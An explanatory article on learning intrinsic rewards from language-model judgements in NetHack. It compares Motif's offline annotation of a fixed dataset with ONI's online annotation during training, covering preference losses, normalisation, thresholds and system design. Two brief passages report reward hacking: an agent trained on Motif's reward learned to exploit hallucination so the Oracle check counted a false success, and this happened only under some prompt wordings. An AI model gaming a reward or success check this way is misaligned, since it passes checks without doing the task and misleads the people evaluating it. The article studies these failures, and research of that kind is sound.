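# Offline and online annotation when learning rewards from language-model feedback

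## How a language model's judgements become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives an observation from its environment, takes an action, and gets back a new observation and a number, the reward. One action and the observation that follows it make up an environment step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to maximize the total reward. Usually a person writes the reward function by hand, but researchers have recently also derived rewards from language models. A pretrained model reads short descriptions of what the agent observes and judges which suggest progress, and the researchers then fit a reward function to those judgements.

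Researchers can collect the judgements before or during the agent's training. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) collected them beforehand from a fixed set of observations in *Motif*. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) introduced ONI, a system that collects them during training from the agent's own observations. Both papers use the computer game NetHack, and they share two authors. Most of the direct evidence about how the two approaches differ comes from these papers, so the game's properties matter a good deal.

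### NetHack and sparse reward

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987, played in a text terminal. The player must descend through more than 50 levels to fetch an amulet and then escape with it. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues turned the game into a test environment for reinforcement learning, with 93 available actions, in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020). The game generates new levels for every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a route. An expert usually needs tens of thousands of turns to win, and an average winning game can last hundreds of thousands.

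The extrinsic reward is the reward an environment gives for the task itself. In NetHack, how often it arrives varies a lot between tasks. In the Score task, the reward is the change in the game's own score from one step to the next, which gives the agent something to learn from fairly early. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses this task as its main NetHack training environment. In the Oracle task, the agent gets 50 for reaching the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and zero otherwise.

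The Oracle task is an example of sparse reward. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, never gets near the Oracle, and collects zero in every episode. A long run of zeros gives the learning algorithm no reason to prefer one action over another. Küttler's group trained its baseline agents for a billion steps, and none of them found the Oracle apart from one lucky episode. (Success rates on this task need some care. The environment's check accepts a hallucinating agent that sees some other monster as the Oracle, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how an agent trained with Motif's reward learned to exploit this.)

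A common remedy is an intrinsic reward, a second reward that guides learning where the extrinsic one is silent. Zheng and colleagues write the combination as

$$\bar r(o_t) = r(o_t) + \beta\, r^{\text{int}}(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $r$ is the extrinsic reward and $\beta$ sets the weight of the intrinsic one. Researchers sometimes drop the extrinsic term altogether and let the agent learn from $r^{\text{int}}$ alone.

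The hard part is deciding what $r^{\text{int}}$ should reward. An expert can write it by hand, but has to start again for each new task. It can also reward novelty. Random Network Distillation, a widely used method of this kind, rewards the agent for observations that a small network predicts badly, which are assumed to be unfamiliar. Küttler and colleagues found that it helped on several of their tasks, but doubted that novelty would be enough for NetHack, because the game keeps generating new levels and the agent is constantly in novel states. The agent also needs some idea of which new things matter. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open a locked door and finds a key. A person would know at once that the key is useful, but the agent can't know this until it has tried it.

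A language model may have learned that sort of knowledge from text, though this depends on the model. When Klissarov's group asked about NetHack, the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 gave a full account of the game and its goal. FLAN-T5 XXL, an older model, incorrectly described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

### Captions and the annotator

The language model in these pipelines is the annotator, which reads text about an observation and returns a judgement. In NetHack, the text comes from the game itself, which prints a message such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" on about 10 to 20% of its screens. Both groups use these messages as captions, short texts attached to observations, and the caption is empty on the remaining screens. In a game without messages, a separate captioning model could in principle write the captions.

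Captions leave out a lot, including the map and the character's health, so the annotator can't tell whether a character that kills a newt is at full health or close to death.

In Motif, and in the version of ONI closest to it, the annotator compares two captions at a time. It is prompted to recall what it knows about NetHack, analyse both captions, and answer 1, 2 or None. The two observations and this label form a preference pair. In one published example, Llama 2 chose a message reporting a staircase up and an orcish helm over "It's solid stone.", explaining that a staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and a helm might help in a fight. The first reason is mistaken, because the message reports stairs leading up. The label is still defensible, and the example is typical of the annotator's judgements, which are plausible but include errors. Given an empty caption and "It's solid stone.",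 Llama 2 answered None.

### Why the annotator does not score every step

The simplest design would send every observation to the annotator and reward the agent according to each label, but the annotator is too slow. Zheng and colleagues trained their agents for two billion steps in 19 to 20 hours. In that time, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model running on its own graphics processor labelled about 810,000 captions, or roughly 0.04% of the steps. At that rate, one processor would need more than five years to label every step. This estimate is somewhat too high, since most screens have no caption and many captions recur, so a stored label can be reused for every repeat. The annotator must still label each new caption.

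The way round this problem is to train a reward model, a method that predates language-model annotators. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on human judgements, but paying people to score thousands of hours of play would have cost far too much. Instead, they asked people to compare pairs of short clips and trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict a reward that would explain the answers. The agent then learned from the predicted reward, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment.

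Motif and ONI's pairwise version replace the human judges with a language model. Motif's reward model is a small network that reads the caption character by character and outputs one number, using little enough compute to run at every step. It also scores unlabelled captions, which is useful if they resemble labelled ones but risky otherwise.

### From preferences to numbers

The annotator's labels say which of two observations is better. The agent needs a number for each observation separately. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ lets the score $r$ take any value, positive or negative. With a reward model $r_\phi$,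 where $\phi$ stands for the network's weights, the probability that observation $o_1$ beats $o_2$ is

$$P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives 1.0 to the caption with the staircase and 0.0 to the one about solid stone. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers the staircase caption is $e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{0}) = 2.718/3.718$, or about 0.73.

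Training compares such predictions with the annotator's actual labels and adjusts $\phi$ to reduce a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the label that came back:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\,q \log P + (1-q)\log(1-P)\,\big].$$

Here $P$ is short for the probability above, that $o_1$ beats $o_2$, so $1-P$ is the probability that $o_2$ wins. The label enters as the number $q$: 1 if the annotator preferred $o_1$, 0 if it preferred $o_2$, and ½ if it answered "neither". $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the preference pairs. In the example, the three possible labels would have these effects:

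| Label | Loss with rewards 1.0 and 0.0 | Direction of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Staircase is better | 0.31 | widens the gap between the two rewards |
| Solid stone is better | 1.31 | closes the gap, then reverses it |
| Neither | 0.81 | closes the gap; the loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the rewards are equal |

A "neither" label therefore pulls the two rewards together. Motif's annotator gives this label both when it finds two captions equally good and when it cannot compare them. Christiano and colleagues treated these cases separately. They counted half a vote for each clip when their human judges called two clips equally good, and discarded the pair when the judges could not compare them. Klissarov's group wanted the annotator to be able to decline when uncertain, because this keeps some mistaken labels out of the data. However, two captions it cannot compare are then pulled towards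 the same reward, as if it had found them equally good. The loss is still used beyond NetHack. *PrefMoE* (2026), a method for learning rewards from preferences, uses the same cross-entropy, with a tie coded as 0.5, but compares stretches of behaviour and adds up the rewards within each.

The labels leave one thing about the reward completely open. Add a constant $c$ to every reward, and the probability becomes

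$$\frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)+c}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)+c}+e^{r_\phi(o_2)+c}} = \frac{e^{c}\,e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{c}\,\big(e^{r_\phi(o_1)}+e^{r_\phi(o_2)}\big)} = P_\phi(o_1 \succ o_2).$$

Rewards of 5.0 and 4.0 predict a preference of 0.73 just as 1.0 and 0.0 do. Only the difference counts, so no quantity of preference pairs can settle where zero lies. (Scale is another matter: doubling the gap to 2.0 raises the probability to 0.88.)

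The agent, however, does respond to the constant. An extra 4.0 at every step would reward it for merely staying alive, and a large negative constant would encourage it to die early. Researchers therefore have to set the zero point separately. Christiano's group shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero, and Klissarov and colleagues did the same and then discarded every reward below the median. These statistics are easy to compute once for a fixed dataset, but the average changes when labels keep arriving during training.

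### Offline and online annotation

A language model can label a fixed dataset of observations before the agent trains, as in Motif (offline annotation), or label observations the agent produces during training, as in ONI (online annotation).

Offline annotation is different from offline reinforcement learning, where "offline" describes how the agent learns. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines that as learning from a dataset collected once, with no interaction with the environment during training. In Motif, the labelling is finished before the agent's training starts, but the agent plays NetHack throughout training. Motif's dataset contains observations but no actions or rewards, so it is not sufficient for ordinary offline reinforcement learning.

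Offline annotation can be combined with offline reinforcement learning. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes a robot-learning system in which a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, compares pairs of observations from a fixed dataset. A reward model trained on those preferences then scores the whole dataset, and a policy learns from the scored data by offline reinforcement learning. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, also label a fixed dataset but train the policy directly on the preferences, without a reward model. Online annotation does not combine with offline reinforcement learning in this way, because the agent does not act during training and so produces no new observations to label.

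The language model's weights stay fixed even when annotation is online. An ONI run updates the policy and, in the versions that have one, the reward model, but not the language model. Motif's annotator is also an off-the-shelf model without any training on NetHack.

In the pairwise setting, the annotator is a fixed language model that takes two captions and returns a label. Its input doesn't include how long the agent has trained or how well it plays, so the same two captions should get the same label at the first step and at the billionth. Human feedback can change as the agent improves, since a trainer may praise a beginner for something they would not remark on in an expert. Sampling adds a little randomness to the model's answers, but Motif and ONI both keep it low with a temperature of 0.1. They also use the same pairwise prompt.

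The choice of annotator can also affect results, so a fair test of timing has to use the same annotator for offline and online annotation. Klissarov's group got better agents from larger Llama 2 models. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with the newer Llama 3.1, the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions did not differ significantly on the Score and Oracle tasks.

Timing changes which observations get labelled and when the reward for them becomes available. Halfway through training, an agent might reach a part of the dungeon where the game prints messages it has never seen. With offline annotation, if the dataset lacked those messages, the reward model extrapolates from similar text, and its estimate stays fixed for the rest of the run. With online annotation, the new captions can go to the annotator, and the reward model can learn from the labels once they come back. Until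 then, the agent gets either an estimated reward or no reward for those messages. The annotator would have given the same labels in either case, but the reward can still differ because a reward model's output for one caption depends on all the other pairs it trained on.

Four questions matter most in comparing the pipelines. One is how well the labelled observations cover the kinds of observation the agent will meet. Klissarov's group assumes that its dataset covers enough of the game. Zheng's group objects that collecting a diverse dataset often requires an agent that already has a workable reward, which is what's missing.

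Distribution shift, a difference between the observations the reward model trained on and those it has to score, is closely tied to coverage. As the agent improves, it encounters new observations, and a reward that worked early in training may mislead it later. Updating the reward during training may help, but the agent then has to learn from a reward that keeps changing.

The resources required are the calls to the annotator, the environment steps used to gather data, and the engineering needed to run everything at once. The remaining question is whether an agent trained on one of these rewards explores far enough to reach places, such as the deeper staircases or the Oracle, that an agent trained on the extrinsic reward alone almost never reaches.

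## Labelling a fixed dataset before training

Motif runs in three phases, each finishing before the next begins. A language model labels pairs of observations from a fixed dataset, a reward model learns from the labels, and an agent then trains on the reward. The dataset must be collected first, which Klissarov and colleagues did by recording another agent.

### Collecting the observations

The recorded agent was an existing NetHack baseline called Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, which despite its name contains no language model. The researchers trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning for 1 billion steps to maximize the game score, and saved 100 episodes of its play every 100 million steps. They repeated this with 10 random seeds, for a total of about 10,000 episodes and 10 million observations.

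Saving at intervals during training gives the dataset messages from both weak early play and stronger play near the end. The game's random levels add more variety, and a few episodes scored far above the rest because the dungeon happened to suit the agent.

From these observations the researchers drew 500,000 pairs at random and used the same pairs in every experiment. The pairs contain at most 1 million observations, so at least nine in ten never reached the annotator. The draw also can't have been uniform over all screens. At least 80% of NetHack screens have no message, so a uniform draw would produce two blank captions in at least 64% of pairs. The paper reports identical captions in only 5 to 10% of pairs, so screens with messages must be much more common in the sample than in the game.

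### Annotating the pairs

The annotator was the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The researchers replaced its system prompt, the instruction that comes before every question, with one that told the model to act as an honest judge of good play and progress in NetHack. With some other prompts, the model had described events that were not in the messages. The new wording helped reduce these errors. Zheng and colleagues later used the same system prompt in every version of ONI.

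The main prompt includes instructions to recall the game, compare the two messages and choose between them. It also includes a preference, which by default is for agents that maximize the score, for example by killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. The model must base its analysis only on the text of the messages and its knowledge of NetHack, and must answer in a fixed format.

Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model for its reasoning before its answer, so each label comes at the end of several paragraphs and a program has to extract it. Motif's parser searches for the phrase "best description" followed by one of the three answers, allowing small differences in spacing and punctuation. If it finds nothing, the script asks the model again in the same conversation, repeating the required format. If the second attempt also fails, the script drops the pair.

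The overall response rate was around 90% for most prompts, which would leave roughly 450,000 labelled pairs. A dropped pair has no effect on the reward model, unlike a pair labelled "None". Losing a tenth of the data probably matters little unless the failures cluster on particular kinds of message. Newer models also answer more reliably. In *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), which used almost the same procedure to train an agent in several separate skills, Llama 3.1 gave a usable answer for about 98% of pairs.

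When both captions are identical, the script assigns "neither" without calling the model.

Since no agent is training while the dataset is labelled, annotation can run at whatever pace the hardware allows. The code that Klissarov and colleagues released splits the dataset into chunks that different machines can label in parallel, and it can resume after an interruption. The release also includes the finished labels, so another group can skip annotation and start from reward training.

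### Training the reward model

Motif's character-level reward model is a convolutional network. It reads only the message, so every observation with the same message gets the same score.

Klissarov and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the labelled pairs and held back the other 20% for validation. They stopped after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), around when the validation loss stopped improving. In the released code, each update uses 1,024 pairs, so training takes fewer than 4,000 updates.

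A low validation loss shows that the network can predict the annotator's labels on pairs it hasn't trained on, but not that those labels are right. The validation pairs also come from the same recorded episodes as the training pairs, so the loss gives little indication of how the network would score messages from parts of the game that the recorded agent never reached.

### From raw scores to the agent's reward

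The network's raw scores still need some processing before they are suitable for training an agent. The researchers first normalise them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. This deals with the arbitrary zero point that preference labels leave open, and puts the scores on a standard scale. They then apply a threshold and an episodic count:

$$r^{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,r_\phi(m) \ge \epsilon\,\big]\cdot\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^3}.$$

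Here $m$ is the message and $r_\phi(m)$ is its normalised score. The bracketed term equals 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. $N(m)$ is the episodic count, the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, including this time.

The threshold is the 50th quantile, or median, of the scores, so roughly the lower half become zero. The researchers chose it to reduce noise from mistaken labels. The price is that the agent can no longer tell a harmful event from a dull one, because both now earn nothing. (The cut falls at the median while normalisation puts zero at the mean. If the median is below the mean, some messages just above the cut keep a small negative reward.)

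Dividing the reward by the cube of the message's count leaves little to gain from repetition. The agent gets the full reward the first time a message appears, an eighth the second time and a twenty-seventh the third, so the total stays below 1.21 times the first reward however often the message repeats. The count resets each episode and applies to exact messages, so killing a newt and killing a gecko are counted separately. Without the count, the agent can get stuck chasing objects that it has no action to use.

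### One message from pair to reward

Suppose the recorded agent searches a wall and the game prints "You find a hidden door." The observation goes into the dataset, and the random draw pairs it with a screen showing "It's solid stone." Llama 2 outputs its analysis and then the answer 1, meaning that the first description is better. The parser extracts the 1, and the labelled pair is added to the training set.

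Suppose the network gives the hidden door message a 0.6 probability of winning this comparison. The derivative of the loss with respect to that message's score is $P - q$, where $P$ is the predicted probability and $q$ is the label, so here it is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$. The derivative for the solid stone message has the same size and the opposite sign. Training moves against the derivative to reduce the loss, which raises the hidden door's score and lowers the solid stone's. If the network had already predicted 0.95, the derivatives would have a size of only 0.05. A message's final score depends on every pair in which it appears, and also on pairs with similar text, such as "You find a hidden passage.", because the same weights process both.

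The table continues with made-up scores, based on an assumed mean of 0.8 and standard deviation of 1.2 for the raw scores, and an assumed median of −0.1 after normalisation. In the second message, the player has kicked their pet kitten.

| Stage | Finding a hidden door | Kicking the kitten |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3.2 | −1.6 |
| After normalisation | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| After the threshold | 2.0 | 0 |
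| First appearance in an episode | 2.0 | 0 |
| Second appearance | 0.25 | 0 |
| Third appearance | 0.07 | 0 |

The agent then trains on a weighted sum of this intrinsic reward and the extrinsic reward. Motif gives the intrinsic reward a weight of 0.1, so the first hidden door in an episode adds 0.2. The extrinsic reward has a weight of 0.1 on the Score task and 10 on the sparse-reward tasks. The agent has the same design as the recorded baseline. It receives the map and the character's statistics as well as the messages, so it can learn to act on information that the reward model never receives.

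The example also shows why such a reward can help with exploration. A hidden door has no value in itself, but there may be something useful behind it. Motif rewards the agent as soon as it finds the door, so the agent does not have to trace a gain that comes perhaps hundreds of steps later back to that discovery.

### Inspecting the reward before training an agent

Once the reward model is ready, anyone can rank the dataset's messages by score and look for mistakes, which takes far less computation than training an agent. Klissarov and colleagues did this with held-out messages. The highest-scoring messages include those about opening a door, moving a boulder, descending the stairs, finding a hidden door and killing various monsters. Messages about unknown commands, kicks aimed at a pet and confirming an attack on a peaceful character rank near the bottom.

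The lists also contain errors. "It's a wall." is among the highly preferred messages, although it reports nothing useful. "You swap places with your kitten." is among the least preferred, although it describes a harmless everyday event. The error about the kitten does not affect the agent, because the threshold sets all low scores to zero. The wall message does earn the agent a reward, but the episodic count limits how much.

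The researchers also noticed that the annotator generally favoured longer messages, and warned that this bias might make the reward worse. The bias isn't obvious from the published lists, since each has both short and long messages. Plotting score against message length for events of similar value would be a more direct check. Length can still be a useful clue, though, because NetHack sometimes prints several events together, such as when the player kills a monster and gains a level at once.

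Plotting the reward at each step of an episode shows how it changes as the agent plays, which ranking single messages doesn't. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) plotted a learned reward this way in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, using a small grid world where the agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The reward marked the key and the door as important steps towards the goal. The same kind of plot for a recorded NetHack episode would show whether the reward comes at sensible moments or is mostly noise.

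### Labelling the same pairs under new prompts

A fixed dataset can also be labelled more than once. To get a different reward, the researchers change the stated preference in the prompt, run all the pairs through the annotator again and train a new reward model, without needing to collect new observations. The released data contains eight sets of labels for the same pairs, covering six prompts and, for the default prompt, three sizes of Llama 2.

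When the pairs are fixed, a difference between two rewards can't come from the observations. In an online run, a new prompt changes the reward, which changes how the agent plays and therefore which observations get labelled, so it is harder to separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the observations.

Klissarov and colleagues used different prompts to steer agents towards three kinds of behaviour. They told the annotator to prefer agents that maximize their gold in the Gold Collector prompt, agents that go down the dungeon in the Descender prompt, and agents that fight in the Monster Slayer prompt. They also ruled out other aims in each prompt. In the Gold Collector prompt, for example, they told the annotator never to prefer agents that fight or descend.

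They compared each agent with one trained on labels from a "zero-knowledge" prompt, which includes no stated preference, so the model must infer what counts as progress. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals from five training runs.

| Agent | Measure | Improvement | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Collector | Gold collected | +106% | 64% to 157% |
| Descender | Descents | +17% | 9% to 26% |
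| Monster Slayer | Monsters killed | +150% | 140% to 161% |

All three prompts moved behaviour in the intended direction, and none of the intervals includes zero. The effect on descents is much smaller than the other two. The comparison covers only the measure each prompt was meant to increase, so it does not show whether the prohibitions worked, for instance whether the Gold Collector fought less.

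The changes in the reward help to explain these results. For each prompt, the researchers looked for the messages that rose furthest in the ranking. They compared ranks because two reward models can use different scales for their scores. For the Gold Collector, most of these messages concerned money, and some concerned doors. For the Descender, they included a door that resists opening, the return of the character's sight and a remark that the moon is full. The researchers read most of these as signs of exploration, but the message about the moon is unrelated to going downstairs. Messages about stairs may already have ranked high under the zero-knowledge prompt, which would leave them little room to rise and might also explain the modest gain in descents.

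The warning signs are clearer in the Monster Slayer's list. The messages that rose include missing a newt and being bitten by a jackal, so the reward favours fights that are going badly. A request to confirm an attack on the player's own dog also rose, although messages about harming pets were among the lowest under the default prompt. The annotator had taken the instruction to prefer combat literally. Someone who read this list before training the agent could have added an exception for pets to the prompt.

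*MaestroMotif* has an example of such a repair. Its agent has five skills, each with its own prompt and reward model: exploring a level, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers, and using altars to identify items. The shared part of the prompt tells the annotator that its top priority is to avoid angering the player's god. The prompt for trading adds a warning against stealing from shops.

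Small changes in wording can also affect what the agent learns. The reworded prompt in Motif calls for much the same judgement as the default, and the two led to similar scores on the Score task. But D'Oro reports in *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* that on the Oracle task, the agent learned to exploit hallucination only with some wordings. A ranked list of messages would probably not have revealed this, because the exploit depended on how the intrinsic and extrinsic rewards combined during training.

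### Choices at each step

Anyone applying the pipeline to another environment would have to remake the choices at each step. Some bad choices show up in the labels or the reward model, while others show up only in the agent's behaviour.

| Step | Choice in Motif | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Episodes from ten stages of a score-trained agent | The new agent often meets messages that are missing from the dataset |
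| Caption | The game message alone | Situations that call for different actions get the same reward |
| Prompt | A preference for score, with three examples | Trivial or unwanted events rank near the top |
| Parser | A text pattern and one retry | Many pairs end up without a label |
| Reward training | 10 epochs | Validation loss is still falling at the end, or has started to rise |
| Threshold | The median score | Too low, and the agent earns reward for trivial events; too high, and reward becomes rare |
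| Episodic count | Cubed, over the whole episode | Too weak, and the agent repeats one event |

Some of the best evidence concerns the choice of caption. Messages alone were enough for a reward that encourages generally good play, but early experiments for *MaestroMotif* showed that they gave too little context for separate skills. A message about a fight, for example, doesn't show whether the character has just gone up or down a level. Klissarov and colleagues therefore also gave the annotator the character's dungeon level and experience level. They included changes in the character's situation over the previous 100 steps, since a hungry character may have been full before or may just have recovered from fainting. Without the statistics, performance fell to about 30% of the full system's, and leaving out only the information about changes caused a similar drop.

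They also changed some other settings. They trained the reward model for 20 epochs and raised the threshold to the 85th quantile for four of the skills and the 95th for exploration, so only the top 15% or 5% of scores earned a reward. A stricter threshold makes sense for a narrow skill, because most events in the game have little to do with it. They limited the count to the last 20 steps, which makes it easier to use in environments where counting over a whole episode is impractical. But an event can then earn its full reward again if it hasn't occurred for 20 steps.

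### A reward that stays fixed

The choice of observations is harder to check in advance, because nobody knows which messages the new agent will meet until it plays. Klissarov and colleagues don't require the recorded agents to have played well, but they "assume sufficient coverage". They don't define how much is sufficient, although they found that removing a good part of the dataset did little harm. *MaestroMotif* took its pairs from an agent already trained with Motif and from recordings of human players. The human games widened the coverage, and the system performed worse without them.

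For simplicity, Motif does not update its reward model on the agent's new observations, and instead chooses to "fully rely on the knowledge acquired offline". The episodic count is therefore the only part of the reward that changes in response to what the agent does. In their work on sequential decision making, Klissarov and colleagues tried to remove the count by showing the annotator pairs of short sequences instead of single observations, with a prompt that discouraged repetition. The agent did about as well as with the count when labels were collected during training, but its performance collapsed when they were collected beforehand. They think this is probably because the policy changes often during training. An agent can find new ways to repeat itself that the recorded episodes don't contain, and the count penalises any exact repeat whether or not the annotator has labelled it.

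## Labelling the agent's own observations during training

ONI runs Motif's three phases at the same time. While the agent plays, a language model labels messages from that run, the learning program updates the reward as labels come in, and the agent trains on whatever reward is available. Training starts with no labels. Zheng and colleagues therefore needed a way to connect a slow language model to a very fast training program, and a reward that makes sense while many labels are still missing.

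### The programs in a run

ONI extends Sample Factory, a library for fast reinforcement learning on a single machine. The library's learning algorithm is an asynchronous version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps using the policy's own recent play. Three kinds of process share the work:

- Rollout workers run 480 copies of the game, carry out the agent's actions and save the observations.
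- Policy workers run the policy network to choose the next actions. They are separate from the rollout workers so that they can process observations from many games in one batch.
- A learner worker gathers the recorded play, updates the policy and sends the number of the latest version to the other workers.

These processes run concurrently, so a game may continue for a moment with a slightly outdated policy. The algorithm allows for this.

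ONI adds a language-model server on a separate machine, because Sample Factory already uses most of the first machine's capacity. An annotation worker puts captions into prompts, sends the prompts to the server over HTTP and returns the labels. ONI also adds two components to the learner: a hash table that stores the label for each caption, and code for training a reward model.

The learner splits its work between two threads. The training thread collects new gameplay, chooses which captions to send for labelling, and updates the policy and the reward model. The feedback thread receives the labels and adds them to the store, so the training thread never has to wait for labels.

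Motif needed much less engineering at this stage. Its reward model was complete before the agent started, so Klissarov and colleagues could connect it to Sample Factory with a few lines of code.

### Why training does not wait for the annotator

ONI labels 11 or 12 captions a second with one A100 graphics processor for the language model, while the agent takes nearly 30,000 steps a second. The annotator is slow partly because it has to write out background knowledge of NetHack and a short analysis before each label.

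If the training thread called the annotator itself and waited, it could not update the policy until the answer came back. Recorded play would pile up in shared memory, and the games would also have to stop once the memory was full. The annotation worker sends captions in batches of 100, and at the average rate a batch takes about nine seconds, enough time for the agent to take roughly 250,000 steps.

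Zheng and colleagues kept the agent playing while the annotator labelled as many messages as it could, after considering pausing the run to let it label more. ONI therefore keeps 80 to 95% of Sample Factory's original speed, but new messages have to wait for a label, and some may never get one.

Single captions go into a last-in-first-out queue, so the annotator labels the newest one first. With a first-in-first-out queue, a backlog would leave the annotator labelling captions from much earlier in the run. Taking the newest first keeps the labels closer to what the agent currently encounters, but leaves older captions waiting. The researchers chose this order for its simplicity, and suggest that a later system could instead pick the captions whose reward is most uncertain.

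### One new caption from first sight to first reward

Suppose the agent kills a soldier ant for the first time in the run. In the simplest version of ONI, called retrieval, the message passes through these steps:

1. A rollout worker carries out the attack and saves the new observation, with the caption "You kill the soldier ant!" The game continues.
2. The training thread receives this stretch of play and looks for the caption in the label store. It finds no entry, so it gives the observation an intrinsic reward of zero and puts the caption in the queue.
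3. The annotation worker takes the caption from the queue, inserts it into the prompt and sends it to the language model.
4. The model writes its analysis and labels the caption as helpful.
5. The feedback thread stores the caption with the value 1.
6. The agent kills another soldier ant. This time the training thread finds the stored 1, and the agent gets its first intrinsic reward for the message.

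The agent never receives a reward for its first kill. ONI's version of PPO makes one pass over each batch of play before moving on to newer play, so the label for that kill arrives too late to change the update.

The delay can also shrink the next reward. Like Motif, ONI divides the intrinsic reward by the cube of the episodic count, which includes appearances from before the label arrived. If the agent kills three soldier ants in one episode and the label arrives just before the third kill, that kill earns a reward of 1/27. The count restarts in the next episode, so the first kill there earns the full reward of 1. On a sparse-reward task, ONI gives the retrieval reward a weight of 0.5, so that first kill adds 0.5 to the agent's total reward.

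The other two versions, classification and ranking, use a reward model, so the agent does not have to wait for a label. If the classification model has already learned that "You kill the jackal!" is helpful, it will probably predict the same for the soldier ant, and the agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it sees that message. The model could also predict wrongly and give zero. In the ranking version, the agent gets the model's current score for the message, after normalisation and a threshold. In both versions, a new label joins the training data and changes the model's estimate only as the network learns from it.

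### Retrieval

For retrieval, the annotator labels one caption at a time as helpful or unhelpful. The reward is the stored label, or zero if there isn't one:

$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t) = \begin{cases} y(c_t) & \text{if the store has a label for } c_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $c_t$ is the caption of observation $o_t$, and its label $y(c_t)$ is 1 for a helpful caption and 0 for an unhelpful one. The agent gets the same reward for an unhelpful caption as for one the annotator hasn't labelled yet.

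The prompt tells the annotator to answer FOO if a message is extremely helpful for making progress in the game, and BAR if it is unhelpful, neutral or lukewarm. These nonsense words are useful because they are unlikely to appear elsewhere in the answer. The prompt also says that a message can be informative to the player without being helpful in this sense. In its four examples, reaching a new experience level, hearing someone count money and picking up five gold pieces are FOO, while a closed door is BAR.

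A new goal requires new labels for some examples as well as a new stated preference. When Zheng and colleagues wanted an agent that fights but doesn't collect gold, they changed the labels on both money examples to BAR, because the old labels would have contradicted the instruction.

### Classification

The classification version uses the same prompt and the same kind of label, but also trains a network to predict the labels. The network reads the message and outputs a number $p_\phi(o_t)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the annotator would call the caption helpful. The reward is

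$$r^{\text{int}}(o_t) = \mathbb{1}\big[\,p_\phi(o_t) > \eta\,\big],$$

which equals 1 if the probability is above the threshold $\eta$ and 0 otherwise. The main experiments use $\eta = 0.5$.

This formula applies to labelled captions too. If the annotator labelled a caption as helpful but the network gives it a probability of 0.4, the agent gets zero reward. Usually that would be a mistake by the network, but it could also correct a bad label. For instance, if the annotator called one monster's death unhelpful and dozens of others helpful, the network might rate them all as helpful.

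Zheng and colleagues tried using the probability itself as the reward, as well as several other thresholds, and performance on their four NetHack tasks stayed much the same. They noticed that the network's outputs move close to 0 or 1 as training goes on. ONI never asks the annotator about the same caption twice, so each caption has a single label and little in training pushes the network's output towards a value in between. The probability would also be a poor measure of value. Finding five gold pieces and finding five hundred could both have a probability of 0.99, because the annotator would almost certainly call both helpful.

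### Ranking

The ranking version is closest to Motif. The annotator compares two captions, and a reward model learns from the answers with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The reward model's scores can take any value, so a major discovery can get a higher reward than a small one.

A queue of single captions doesn't determine which ones to compare, so ONI instead keeps a list of the captions the agent has seen. To form each pair for the annotator, it draws both captions at random from this list. The list includes repeats, and the agent failed to learn without them. A second list holds the labelled pairs, and the reward model trains on random samples from it.

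A new caption is therefore not guaranteed to be labelled. If the list holds a million entries and only one is the message about the soldier ant, the chance that a given pair includes it is about 1 in 500,000. The chance grows as the agent kills more soldier ants, since every kill adds another entry. Until the message appears in a labelled pair, its score depends entirely on what the network has learned from other messages.

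Labels for single captions are also easier to reuse than labels for pairs. With 1,000 different captions, the retrieval and classification versions need at most 1,000 labels, but those captions form 499,500 possible pairs. No practical run could label every pair, so the reward model has to infer consistent scores from a small sample.

### Normalising scores while the data grows

The helpful and unhelpful labels come with a natural zero. Preference pairs do not, so the ranking version normalises its raw scores and applies a threshold, as Motif does. With mean $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and threshold $\nu$, the reward before the episodic count is

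$$z_t = \frac{r_\phi(o_t) - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad r^{\text{int}}(o_t) = \mathbb{1}[\,z_t > \nu\,]\; z_t.$$

Motif can compute all three once. In ONI, the network's scores keep changing, so the program would have to rescore and sort all the stored messages after each update to get an exact median.

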